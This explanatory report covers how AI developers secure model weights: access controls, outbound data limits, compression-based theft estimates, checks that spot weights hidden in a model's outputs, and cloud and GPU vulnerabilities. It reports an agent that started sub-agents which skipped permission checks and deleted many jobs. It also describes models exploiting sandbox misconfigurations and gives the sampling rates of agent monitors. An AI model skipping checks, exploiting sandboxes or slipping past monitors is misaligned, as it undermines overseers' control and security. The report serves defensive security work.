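Anthropic requires a cryptographic signature on each commit to code repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure. It also requires extra reviews for some changes and assigns the critical parts of these repositories to named teams. Claude helps people review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. These rules address the pipeline problem in Larkfield's diagram.

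Other measures in force included divided networks, restricted storage locations, signed software builds and decoy systems to catch intruders. Anthropic called its limits on outbound data preliminary. It also planned to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, so not all 100 applied everywhere. It did not say how many exceptions there were.

Under the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic promises strong protection only against some attackers, including criminal groups, corporate spies and "basic" insiders. It defined a basic insider as one who has no permanent or temporary access to systems that process weights. Anyone who has such access or can request it is a "sophisticated" insider, and Anthropic does not promise to stop them. The two-person rule should still hinder these people, but ASL-3 covers fewer insiders than RAND's SL3.

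Anthropic had expected to need 5 to 10 percent of its employees working on security. In May 2025 the figure was 5.2 percent, including people in "security-adjacent" roles.

### Anthropic's hardening in 2026

Eleven months later, Anthropic decided that its defences were not keeping up. Its new Mythos model was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, its staff were using many more AI agents, and it was adding computing infrastructure quickly. The security team began a company-wide effort in early April 2026, before the summer's incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, lists the results:

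- fewer people and automated programs with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data
- computing clusters that block all outbound traffic by default
- internal services that verify each other's identity before they communicate
- old infrastructure configurations and shared internal services retired
- tighter isolation for the environments where workloads run
- more detailed monitoring of individual machines

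Under the third item, Larkfield's evaluation service could not accept a request just because it came from inside the company's network. An intruder on one machine would also need the credentials of a service allowed to make the request.

Anthropic presents these as results but gives no numbers, so standing access might have fallen from 500 identities to 400, for example, or to five. The list also implies that some clusters did not block outbound traffic by default until 2026, although Anthropic had already reported divided networks and outbound limits in May 2025.

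Anthropic published its latest Risk Report in mid-August, covering February to July. A security blogger summarises the 186-page report in the post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). According to the post, Anthropic lists ten controls on weights. They include most of the 2025 measures, a requirement that privileged cloud users sign in again every hour, and network rules that reject privileged operations from unapproved locations. The network rules resemble the "expected network" condition in AWS's data perimeter.

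Anthropic redacted its caveats to six of the ten controls, and the public version does not identify which six. Anthropic still treats sophisticated insiders and nation-states with novel attack methods as out of scope, and says no frontier developer can currently stop them.

Monitoring of its own AI agents is also incomplete. The blog post describes one automated monitor that reads all the extended reasoning output from common agent tools. Another also sees the instructions, but it reads 25 percent of the most consequential actions by common coding agents and only 0.2 percent of other internal traffic that involves tools. If this monitor picked each request independently, the chance that it would read at least one of an agent's 100 requests in that last group would be:

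**1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18 percent**

The monitor can read a request and still miss a problem. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended this kind of monitoring to most other internal uses of frontier agents.

An incident in the Risk Report shows why monitoring coverage matters. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and Anthropic was not logging that employee's AI use. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff noticed only because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. New controls would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

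Anthropic has also looked for failures in its code sandboxes by running automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal evaluations. It found no case in which a model broke out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden external resources, but it did find models using various misconfigurations, none of which led to a compromise outside the sandbox. The company has moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger isolation and has models try to escape from it.

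Outside evaluators are harder to control because they use their own sandboxes. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to keep the sandbox off the internet by default, except for a connection to the model. This connection lets evaluators test the model without having the weights. Anthropic has also asked them to keep the credentials for the connection outside the sandbox and to verify the setup before every evaluation.

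### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other large developers have published goals for weight security but have said much less about how they meet them. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, uses RAND's scale to recommend security levels for dangerous models. Meta promises in its 2025 Frontier AI Framework to restrict access to a high-risk model and protect it against hacking and theft. xAI wrote in its 2025 Risk Management Framework that its security was sufficient to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its Grok models.

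These three documents do not describe the accounts, networks or approval steps behind the promises. Google DeepMind can draw on Google's long experience of running a cloud, and its internal controls may be stronger than those of companies that publish more, but an outsider cannot tell from its framework.

### Whether a partner's employee is an insider

Anthropic offers Claude through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which also develop AI models. In late 2025 a critic argued that this violated Anthropic's own standard.

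Under its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic promises strong protection against corporate espionage teams, and a critic saw no exemption for teams at the companies that host the weights. A senior executive at one of these companies could give such a team nearly unlimited physical access to the data-centre machines running Claude. The critic thought competent attackers with this access could extract unencrypted weights, because most data centres do not take the precautions needed to stop them. The critic considered such a theft unlikely, since the host would risk prosecution and enormous damage to its business, but pointed out that Anthropic's promise does not depend on an attacker's motives.

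A member of Anthropic's security staff said that the company applies ASL-3 protections in every cloud where it deploys models and has made no exceptions. A second employee argued that the standard did not cover the threat, because Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders from it in May 2025. On this reading, an insider is anyone with authorised access, including a partner's employee. The US government's cybersecurity agency also defines insiders broadly.

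The critic answered that readers would take "insider" to mean someone who works at Anthropic. The standard's wording gives this argument some support. It lists "internal employees" among the attackers it covers and defines the two kinds of insider in a footnote to that phrase. A separate clause requires Anthropic to document how it will meet the same criteria in a partner's environment.

The second employee then narrowed the claim to people authorised to access the weights, and said they did not know why the standard referred to access to "systems that process model weights". Data-centre staff who could reach the machines but were not authorised to access the weights would therefore be covered after all. The employee had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against such staff, but did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners.

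That left a factual disagreement about whether the protection works. In 2025, Anthropic required partners to have equivalent controls, including protections against insiders, logical separation, audit logs and approval for access to model deployments. Others in the discussion pointed to AWS's Nitro system, which is designed so that AWS staff cannot get into customers' machines. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. The critic replied that people with unlimited physical access have often defeated such hardware. Neither side produced a test of the machines that run Claude.

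Anthropic warned in its August 2026 Risk Report that its exposure grows as it adds computing capacity at providers with uneven security, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the 2026 policy as requiring protection against insiders and recommending, with a reference to SL4, that the industry protect against even chief executives. If that reading is right, Anthropic aims for more protection than it has in practice, because sophisticated insiders were still out of scope in August.

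### What the companies say isolation cost

OpenAI said that securing its research environments had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It suspended some research workloads after the July attack and examined them one at a time before restarting them. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, which delayed other research further.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It used the time to strengthen and test its research environments and expand monitoring. According to Fortune, this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns. When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and the company was using smaller training runs and evaluations to check its safeguards.

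OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the inference it monitors, though this varies widely. At that rate, if a training run's inference engine used 1,000 accelerators, monitoring would need roughly 200 more.

The largest reported demand at Anthropic was on staff time. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. After the incidents, Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, and some still needed manual review at the end of August.

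Not all of this time and effort went into isolation, since the engineers also worked on reliability and privacy, and OpenAI used its pause partly for monitoring. Neither company reported the total financial cost or how much later its models would arrive. Much of the reported effort went into moving existing work into safer environments. A company that separated its environments from the start might avoid some of that effort, but it would still need monitoring and reviews, and its staff would still spend time waiting for approval.

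### Who has checked

By June 2024, OpenAI had hired a security consultancy to try to break into its research environment, but it did not publish the firm's name or the results. After the July 2026 attack, OpenAI (2026) brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its account of what the models had done. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, to assess the models' behaviour. All three looked at the incident, so their work does not show whether the August requirements are effective.

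Anthropic had outside auditors examine the initial design of its ASL-3 controls. It called their suggestions important but did not publish them. A design audit can find a missing control, but finding one that staff routinely bypass requires testing the working system. Anthropic also holds several general security certifications and hires outside testers to simulate attacks. It has not said whether any of these testers tried to get from a researcher's account to the weights, or how far they got.

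According to the blog post on the August Risk Report, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since repaired. METR (2026) also published a review of part of the February Risk Report, but that part concerns the risks of automated AI research. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

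| Measure | Developer | Date disclosed | Status at that date | Outside check reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several approvals and expiring access for weight storage | OpenAI | June 2024 | In force | Attack test of the research environment; results unpublished |
| Stronger sandboxes for untrusted code | OpenAI | August 2026 | Partly in force | None of the new sandboxes |
| Fewer shared services and standing privileges | OpenAI | August 2026 | Changes made; extent not given | None |
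| Second-person approval for access to weights | Anthropic | May 2025 | In force | Audits of the initial ASL-3 design; findings unpublished |
| Approved software only; signed code changes | Anthropic | May 2025 | In force | Same audits |
| Equivalent controls at partners | Anthropic | May 2025 | Required | None specific to Claude's machines |
| Less standing access to systems with weights | Anthropic | August 2026 | Reduced; numbers not given | None |
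| Outbound traffic blocked by default; services verify each other | Anthropic | August 2026 | In force | None |
| Monitoring of internal AI agents | Anthropic | August 2026 | Incomplete, then expanded | METR employee's test; some flaws repaired |

A company's description of a control is reasonable evidence that the control exists, since many employees would know if it did not, but weaker evidence of how widely it applies. For example, OpenAI described narrow, expiring permissions in 2024, but two years later it still had standing privileges left to remove.

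Companies gain little by inventing shortcomings, so their admissions deserve more trust than their claims of success. There is little reason to doubt Anthropic when it says it cannot reliably stop a state attacker, or OpenAI when it says its monitoring missed some runs.

Outsiders could learn much more if an auditor published how many identities can read weights, what share of clusters block outbound traffic, and how many exceptions remain. The auditor could also try to reach a checkpoint, starting with an ordinary researcher's credentials, and report whether the attempt succeeded. The company could close any route the auditor found before the result is published.

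## How far limits on outbound data protect weights

An intruder who gains access to the weights still has to copy them out. Unlike a stolen password, which is a few bytes long and can be sent instantly, a frontier model takes up terabytes and can take days or weeks to copy over a slow connection. Developers can therefore delay theft by limiting how much data may leave the systems that hold the weights, which engineers call an outbound or egress limit.

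### The minimum transfer time

If the files contain S bits and the network lets out at most r bits a second, copying them takes at least:

**T = S / r**

A model with one trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. If outbound data is limited to 1 gigabit a second, copying the weights out takes about 4.4 hours. At 10 megabits a second, it takes about 18.5 days. These are minimum times, because they assume the thief uses the whole permitted rate without a break, and legitimate traffic normally uses some of it.

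The extra days help only if someone notices the theft. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate the thief's chance of finishing as:

**P(finish) = (1 − p)ᵀ**

Here T is in days and p is the chance that the defender detects the theft on any one day. If p is 5 percent, a thief who needs 4.4 hours succeeds 99 percent of the time, and one who needs 18.5 days succeeds 39 percent of the time. Raising p to 20 percent cuts that 39 percent to under 2 percent. A slow connection therefore protects weights best when monitoring is good.

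Larkfield can also work out the limit from the time it needs. If its staff would take a week to notice and stop a leak, the limit for this model has to be below about 26 megabits a second.

### Alarms, software limits and hardware caps

An alarm compares outgoing traffic with the usual pattern and alerts staff when something looks wrong. It doesn't slow the traffic, and a patient thief can stay below the level that triggers it. If a cluster normally sends 1 gigabit a second and the alarm goes off at 10 percent above that, a thief could take almost 100 megabits a second unnoticed and finish copying the weights in about two days.

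A software rate limit delays or drops data sent faster than a set speed. *SNAS* (2026) describes one for sandboxed code on Snowflake, a cloud data platform. A small program in the host machine's operating system sets the earliest time each packet may leave, and administrators can set the limit for each machine. The limit is meant to stop sandboxes from using too much of the network, but it would also slow a thief copying out model weights.

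However, a thousand machines limited to 10 megabits a second each can together send 10 gigabits a second, enough to move 2 terabytes in 27 minutes. Larkfield would therefore need a limit on the total as well. An intruder who takes control of the host's operating system could also raise or remove the per-machine limit.

A hardware cap is a device or link that cannot carry data faster than a fixed rate, whatever commands it receives. To exceed that rate, an intruder would have to replace the equipment or bypass it.

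In May 2025, Anthropic described controls that restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold weights. When bandwidth use looks unusual, security systems can block the traffic. Anthropic wanted limits so low that stealing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had already compromised much of its infrastructure. The limits were not yet that low, but Anthropic expected to reach that point over time. In the full report on its ASL-3 protections, it said that its first implementation would almost certainly not be perfect.

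Anthropic's announcement gives no rate, so outsiders can't use it to calculate how long a transfer would take. The company says that setting the limits has already made its staff better at detecting and responding to attacks, because they had to find out what data was leaving its internal systems.

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires a hardware cap on the rate of outbound data at the boundary of each weight enclave. The cap is meant to prevent theft even if nobody detects the attempt. Each company sets its own rate, based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. Systems that need large amounts of data belong inside the enclave, so that their traffic doesn't have to cross the boundary. The company must also test regularly whether data can get out. Larkfield could do this by trying to send out a large file of random numbers and checking that both the cap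 and the alarm work.

Thiergart and colleagues state that the cap depends on the protected model being much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. A company that doesn't meet this condition has to use other controls. The size difference narrows when thieves shrink the weights or customers ask for more output.

### How small a thief can make the weights

Companies commonly compress models to a half or a quarter of their original size to run them more cheaply. These compressed models have to stay fast and accurate in everyday use. A thief could compress a model further, because they can use time and computing power afterwards to repair a badly damaged copy.

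Brown and colleagues tested how much difference this makes, using two small open models from the Qwen2 family. They measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 percent.

| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction in size | MMLU accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 16 (original) | None | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9% |
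| | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4% |
| 7 billion weights | 16 (original) | None | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 11 times | 48.5% |

The smaller model lost less than two points of accuracy when compressed to one-fourteenth of its size, a ratio that Brown and colleagues round to 16-fold. Exam scores may understate the damage. On a separate test of predicting ordinary web text, the same copy's error rose from 3.28 to 3.69, so its average uncertainty about the next token grew by about half.

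The larger model fared much worse, but it also received only a twentieth as much repair, so the experiment does not show whether larger models are harder to compress. Brown and colleagues suspect they are easier. They estimate that an open model with 70 billion weights might shrink 160-fold, because its compressed numbers stayed close to the originals. But they did not fully test that model's performance, and small numerical errors can add up until a model no longer works well. A defender should plan for about a 14-fold reduction and treat claims of 100-fold or more as unproven.

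If c is the reduction in size, the minimum transfer time becomes:

**T = S / (c × r)**

| Permitted rate | 2 terabytes, uncompressed | At one-fourteenth of the size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 19 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 32 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 13 days |

To keep its week of warning, Larkfield would have to lower its limit from 26 megabits a second to less than 2. Smaller models would need an even lower limit, so one chosen for the largest model gives them little protection. At 10 megabits a second, an attacker could copy out a model with 30 billion weights, which takes up 60 gigabytes, in 13 hours without any compression.

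Brown and colleagues also tried three defenses. One, training a model so that its weights were harder to compress, helped by only 3 to 10 percent. Another, regularly rearranging the weights so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together, looked less promising once they found a way around it for a single layer with little computation, though rebuilding a whole model that way proved much harder.

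The third defence, a hidden watermark in the weights, can show where a stolen copy came from but does not prevent theft. The researchers embedded 128 bits recording the time and place of origin, which took a tenth of a second, and recovered all of them after further training. They did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove the mark. Larkfield could mark its training, evaluation and production copies differently, so that it could trace a leaked model to the account it came from. Marking changes the files, so each copy would need its own manifest and signature.

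### How much data has to leave

A company that uses its best model only internally can keep the permitted outbound rate very low, but a production server has to send customers the output they request. Brown and colleagues estimated daily output per user for four kinds of service, assuming 100 million daily users. The last two columns follow from those figures for a model with 1.8 trillion weights (3.6 terabytes).

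| What the service sends | Data per user per day | Average total rate | Time for the model to leave at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 30 kilobytes | 280 megabits a second | 29 hours |
| Text and images | 1.5 megabytes | 14 gigabits a second | 34 minutes |
| Text, images and voice | 30 megabytes | 280 gigabits a second | 1.7 minutes |
| All of these and video | 1.2 gigabytes | 11 terabits a second | 3 seconds |

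Even with text alone, the company sends out almost as much data each day as the model contains. In practice, the limit would have to be higher still to allow for peaks in traffic. A cap on total volume offers almost no protection for a popular service with video.

A thief could not take over all this traffic without customers noticing, so Brown and colleagues assume the thief controls at most 0.2 percent of the accounts and can use a tenth of the data sent to them. If the service sends only text, the thief would need about 6,000 days to extract the uncompressed model. Brown and colleagues also assume a 0.1 percent daily chance of detection, which gives the thief a 0.25 percent chance of finishing undetected. Compressing the weights 32-fold cuts the time to 188 days and raises that chance to 83 percent. If the service also sends images, the thief can extract the compressed model in under four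 days.

These estimates depend heavily on the chance of detection, which the researchers assumed rather than measured. They also kept it constant, although a thief who moves more data is probably easier to notice.

The company can compress its own traffic too, which lets it lower the limit without withholding anything from customers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to predict a conversation's text, so that only the less predictable parts needed much space. With nothing lost, the text shrank to about a tenth of its size using versions of the model adapted to different topics, and to 18 percent using a general-purpose model. If a text service's limit fell tenfold as a result, the 29 hours in the table would become 12 days.

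A gateway outside the limit would have to decompress the text before customers saw it. Both sides need to run the same prediction model and get exactly the same results, because a tiny numerical difference can garble the rest of the text. In tests on mathematics problems, asking a model to rewrite its answers more concisely reduced them to 3 or 4 percent of their original size, but the customer then receives a different text.

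In the most extreme version, the strong model sends only yes-or-no answers. A weaker model attempts a problem, sends the strong model ten questions about its solution, and uses the answers to revise it, so only ten bits have to leave the protected system. Rinberg and colleagues tried this with two of Anthropic's models, Haiku and the stronger Opus. Of the problems that Haiku had failed but Opus could solve, Haiku then solved 23 to 72 percent in the easier tests and 7 to 38 percent in the harder ones.

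Much of that improvement came from Haiku checking its own work. When Haiku answered its own questions without help from Opus, it did nearly as well in most tests and better in two. Answers from Opus never added more than about nine percentage points, even though Opus could see the correct solution while answering. The researchers also did not test essays, advice or other open-ended writing. Lossless compression is therefore the more dependable gain for now.

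### Checking the answers for hidden data

Limits on volume do not reveal whether a hijacked server has hidden part of the weights in an answer. Another server can check for this by regenerating some of the answers. A model chooses each token partly at random, and a number called the seed determines the random choices, so a second server with the same model, prompt and seed should produce almost the same text.

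Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) designed such a check in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. A trusted server picks logged answers at random and calculates how plausible each token is, given the seed. Honest servers sometimes produce different results because processors can round numbers differently, so the check has to tolerate small differences. The researchers calculated the most information a thief could hide within that tolerance.

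The paper reports tests of the check on 500 prompts and four open models with between 3 and 30 billion weights. For the largest model, the check left a thief less than 0.5 percent of the original capacity, which would slow a theft at least 200-fold. Stealing a one-terabyte model through 1,000 gigabytes of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of one. The paper gives the false alarm rate as under 1 percent in one place and 0.01 percent in another, which would mean up to 10,000 or about 100 false alarms per million tokens checked.

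A later paper, *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026), reports that an attacker who controls the prompts can double the hidden capacity, which lowers the estimated slowdown to about 100-fold. Detection also depends on how closely the checking server matches the original. *DiFR* (2025), a study of similar checks, reports reliable detection when the two matched closely, but some of the smallest deviations went undetected when honest results came from a mix of processors and software.

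Sounding an alarm for every mismatched token would be useless, because many honest answers contain one. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found at least one mismatch in between 41 and 87 percent of honest answers, depending on the model. Their method adds up weak evidence across many answers, giving more weight to mismatches that rounding is unlikely to explain. It keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 percent, however long the monitoring lasts, provided that the prompts, model and software stay similar to those used to calibrate it.

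They tested four models on 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers each. When the attacker could not see the seed, the method caught every attack, typically after 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knew the seed was much harder to catch. In that case, the method always caught one model leaking 0.026 bits per token but never caught another leaking 0.030. It raised no false alarms, but the streams reused a limited set of recorded answers, so this is weaker evidence than 1,000 separate trials would be.

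For comparison, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tried the 2025 check with an alarm set to go off at the first token it classed as dangerous. It raised false alarms on nearly all honest streams and missed every attack in which the attacker could not see the seed. The 2025 design did not specify how to combine results over time, so this is a failure of one way of using it and is separate from the original limit on hidden capacity.

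At 0.03 bits per token, an intruder would need more than 500 trillion tokens to send out a 2-terabyte model, but only about 8,500 tokens, the length of a long article, to send out a 256-bit encryption key. Output checking can make the theft of large weights very slow, but it does little to protect short secrets, so Larkfield's production servers should hold as few keys and passwords as possible.

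The guarantees also require logs that the intruder cannot alter, random choices they cannot influence and a trustworthy checking server. That server needs its own copy of the weights, which must also be guarded. But it only has to report whether an answer passed, so Rinberg and colleagues suggest giving it a far lower outbound limit than a production server. Checking an answer is also cheaper than generating one, because the server can process the finished text all at once.

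### Fast links inside the company

Most traffic around a frontier model stays inside the company, and much of it has to be fast, including the weight updates in reinforcement learning. Saving a 2-terabyte checkpoint every hour takes an average of 4.4 gigabits per second. A link that fast can also carry a stolen copy in an hour, and a slower one would delay training.

A limit at the company's outer edge doesn't slow these internal transfers. An intruder in the training account could try to copy the weights at full speed to a less protected account, then look for an easier way to get them out. Larkfield's sandbox account, for example, has open access to the internet. The company therefore also needs limits between its accounts, each based on what that connection is for.

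Some of those limits can be very low, because researchers need only small tables of results from their jobs on the large model. If the training account could send the research account no more than one gigabyte a day, transferring 2 terabytes of weights would take 2,000 days, or 143 days if the weights were reduced to one-fourteenth of that size. Moving checkpoints between training and the weight store requires a fast connection, so Larkfield has to depend on permissions, encryption keys and reviewed software there.

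Copying checkpoints between sites is harder to protect. It requires either a fast long-distance link or physical drives, as in the SL5 draft. Network limits don't apply to physical drives, so the company has to control who can write to them and who carries them.

Production systems can use internal limits too. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the servers that run the language model physically separate from those that send images, voice and video to customers. The language model's servers then need to send only its output, over a slow link, while other machines handle the large files. The image and video models still sit behind a fast connection, so their weights get less protection.

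Outbound limits do nothing against tampering, so Larkfield still needs its signed manifests to reveal altered weights.

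## What security research has found in shared cloud and GPU systems

Cloud accounts, sandboxes and outbound limits depend on software, and security researchers regularly find mistakes in it. A research team typically signs up for a service as an ordinary customer, or installs a product on its own machines, and tries to access something it should not be able to. If it succeeds, the team tells the vendor privately and publishes its findings after the vendor fixes the flaw.

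A published report of a security flaw is strong evidence that the flaw existed, since the vendor usually confirms it. But researchers choose targets where they expect to find something and seldom publish failed attempts, so these reports are weak evidence of how common such flaws are. The companies that do most of this research also sell tools for finding the same problems, so they benefit when a flaw sounds alarming.

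Researchers have mostly tested services that many customers share, but a frontier developer may have a training cluster to itself. The findings still matter to a developer like Larkfield, whose cluster runs code that a model wrote, because that code is in the same position as a malicious customer's code.

### Hosting services with many customers

Some companies rent out machines that run their customers' AI models, and they have to keep each customer, or tenant, out of the others' files. This is hard because loading a model can mean running a program. A Pickle file, a common format for models, can contain instructions that run as soon as someone loads it.

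Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, uploaded a model with such instructions to Hugging Face, which hosts models for the public. Hugging Face scanned uploads and flagged dangerous ones, but still ran them because many users depended on the format. The code ran in a container meant to confine it, but a common default setting let the container obtain the identity of the machine it ran on, and with it secrets belonging to the cluster. The researchers concluded that they could have reached other customers' private models. They recommended a setting that stops containers from obtaining the machine's identity.

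Hugging Face also builds and runs small applications for its customers. The containers that ran these applications were well isolated, but the machines that built them could read and overwrite other customers' applications in a shared registry. Wiz advised requiring a login even for internal registries. Hugging Face has since started using Wiz's security products.

Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* reports a similar problem at another host, Replicate. Wiz's *SAPwned* describes the most thorough takeover, at SAP AI Core, a service for training and running models. The researchers began as an ordinary customer. SAP let customers run their own programs but used a traffic filter to keep them off its internal network. SAP had blocked the most dangerous container settings but missed two, which the researchers used to get around the filter.

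Behind the filter, several internal services required no login. Six file stores held customers' code and training data, and an old installation tool let the researchers make themselves administrators of the whole cluster. That gave them access to customers' credentials for AWS, Azure and other services.

SAP fixed the first flaw within weeks, but the researchers bypassed the fix, and SAP didn't finish fixing everything until May 2024. Wiz thought better protection on the internal services could have turned a complete takeover into a minor incident. Anthropic addressed this weakness in 2026 by making its internal services verify each other's identity.

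In 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a flaw that affected trained weights. It was in the software that customers use to upload models to Vertex AI, Google's machine-learning platform. According to *Pickle in the Middle*, the software put the files in a storage area with a predictable name and checked that the area existed, but not who owned it. An outsider could therefore own the area and replace the model with a harmful one.

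Once a customer deployed a harmful model, it ran in a project that Google managed, under an identity that could also read other models deployed there. Researchers read one complete model, including its weights, in their own test environment.

The flaw affected only customers who had not named a storage area themselves and whose default area did not exist yet. Google first made the default area's name unpredictable, then added an ownership check. Customers have to install the new version to get the fix. Even without the fix, Larkfield would have had some protection, because a perimeter rule that lets its identities write only to the company's own storage would have blocked the upload.

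Unit 42 used a language model to help search the code for this flaw and says that this kind of analysis, which once took days, is now much faster. Attackers can use the same method, so developers may have less time to find their own mistakes.

### The software that connects containers to GPUs

A container relies on the NVIDIA Container Toolkit to use an NVIDIA GPU. The toolkit runs on the host machine with high privileges while it prepares the container, so a flaw in the toolkit can give the container control of the host.

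Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025) of Wiz presented a 2024 flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, CVE-2024-0132. The toolkit checked a set of file locations before connecting them to the container, but did not recheck them when earlier connections changed later ones. A malicious container could therefore gain access to the host's files. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.16.2.

The researchers tested the flaw on two live services, where their access depended on the credentials they found on the host. At Replicate, they found the password to a central database that handled customers' requests and results. An attacker could have read or interfered with these, including those for private models. At DigitalOcean, they found a powerful credential for a cluster of more than 700 machines, which exposed models, source code and customers' secrets.

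Larkfield's code sandboxes run on machines that cannot read checkpoints, so code that took over the host would still need another way to reach the weights.

In 2025, researchers found a second flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, with a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes how a privileged helper program accepted settings from the container it was preparing. A malicious container could use those settings to take full control of the host. NVIDIA released a fix that July, and instructions for disabling the affected feature on machines that could not be updated immediately.

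There is little public evidence on whether criminals used this flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), the official record, includes an assessment from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, that lists exploitation as "none". CISA made that entry on 18 July, a day after Wiz published its findings, so it does not cover later attacks.

A machine with no internet connection is still at risk, because the malicious code arrives inside the container's files. Larkfield's training machines are offline, but they install software from the build account, and a malicious container there could carry the attack to them. Wiz recommends adding at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine. Ben-Sasson and Riancho also suggest gVisor, the user-space kernel that OpenAI used for some higher-risk tasks.

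### Default roles with access to everything

Cloud services often need a role in the customer's account, and providers may create one automatically. If that role grants too many permissions, the account can have a serious weakness even if the customer made no mistake.

Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles*, which The Hacker News (2025) covered in May, examined the default roles for several AWS services, including SageMaker, which trains and runs models, and Glue and EMR, which process data. A default role for each of these three could read and write almost every storage area in the customer's account.

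The write permission was more dangerous, because other AWS services keep their scripts and templates in the same storage. In one test, a malicious model from Hugging Face ran in SageMaker and altered Glue scripts. The researchers also described how an intruder could become an account administrator by altering a template that a privileged employee then deployed.

AWS narrowed the default roles and emailed affected customers, who had to correct their existing roles themselves. Its statement said the services were "operating as expected", so AWS evidently regarded the broad permissions as a design choice it could improve, not as a malfunction. Ray, a popular open-source program for spreading machine-learning work across many machines, also created a role with full storage access. Ray's security team had not replied to Aqua Security when the findings came out.

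These roles gave access to storage within a single account, so a default role in Larkfield's research account would expose code and small models but not the weight store. In the training account, the same role could expose every checkpoint. Larkfield's pipeline should reject automatically created roles in any account that handles weights until someone has narrowed their permissions.

Google's Vertex AI has repeatedly had similar problems. In an earlier study, Unit 42 found that custom training jobs ran under an identity with access to all the storage in the customer's project. ThaiCERT's *Privilege Escalation Vulnerability Discovered in Google Vertex AI* (2026) describes defaults that let users with few permissions take over much more powerful service identities.

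Unit 42's *Double Agents* describes how researchers deployed a malicious AI agent on Vertex AI and used its default identity to read every storage area in the customer's project. The same identity let them download private Google software. Google told them that other controls prevented the identity from altering the software that customers run.

Google revised its documentation and advised customers to give each agent a custom identity with only the permissions it needs, which leaves customers to do much of the repair. OECD's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026) describes the work of security researchers, although "exploited" in the headline can easily be read as meaning a breach.

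### Build services that trust the wrong person

A build service compiles and tests code automatically, often whenever someone proposes a change. It may hold credentials that can alter the original code, so it must restrict whose changes it runs.

AWS used its own service, CodeBuild, for several public code repositories, and set filters so that only changes from approved contributors would start a build. Wiz's *CodeBreach* reports that the filters checked contributors' account numbers but did not require an exact match, so someone with a new account could pass as an approved contributor. Wiz's researchers did this for one repository, obtained its credentials from the build machine and made themselves administrators.

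The repository contains AWS's software kit for JavaScript, which many companies use. The kit is also part of the AWS web console, where customers manage their accounts. Wiz argues that an attacker who controlled the repository could have threatened every AWS account. Its researchers proved they could control it, but stopped before testing whether a harmful change could get through AWS's release process and into the console.

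AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) confirms that the researchers gained administrative access. It attributes the problem to the settings of four repositories, not to CodeBuild itself, and says that no customer was affected and that no one else had used the flaw. AWS corrected the filters, replaced credentials and added protection for credentials held in a build machine's memory. CodeBuild customers can require a trusted person to approve an outsider's change before a build starts.

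AWS (2025) reported that an attacker had already used a related weakness to extract from CodeBuild the access credentials for two other AWS repositories. The safest remedy is never to run untrusted code in a build that holds powerful credentials. Larkfield's sandbox for compiling researchers' code follows this rule.

AWS corrected the CodeBuild filters in two days, but other repairs took much longer.

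| Flaw | Reported | Repair completed or published | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAP AI Core | 25 January 2024 | 15 May 2024 | 111 |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit, second flaw | 17 May 2025 | 15 July 2025 | 59 |
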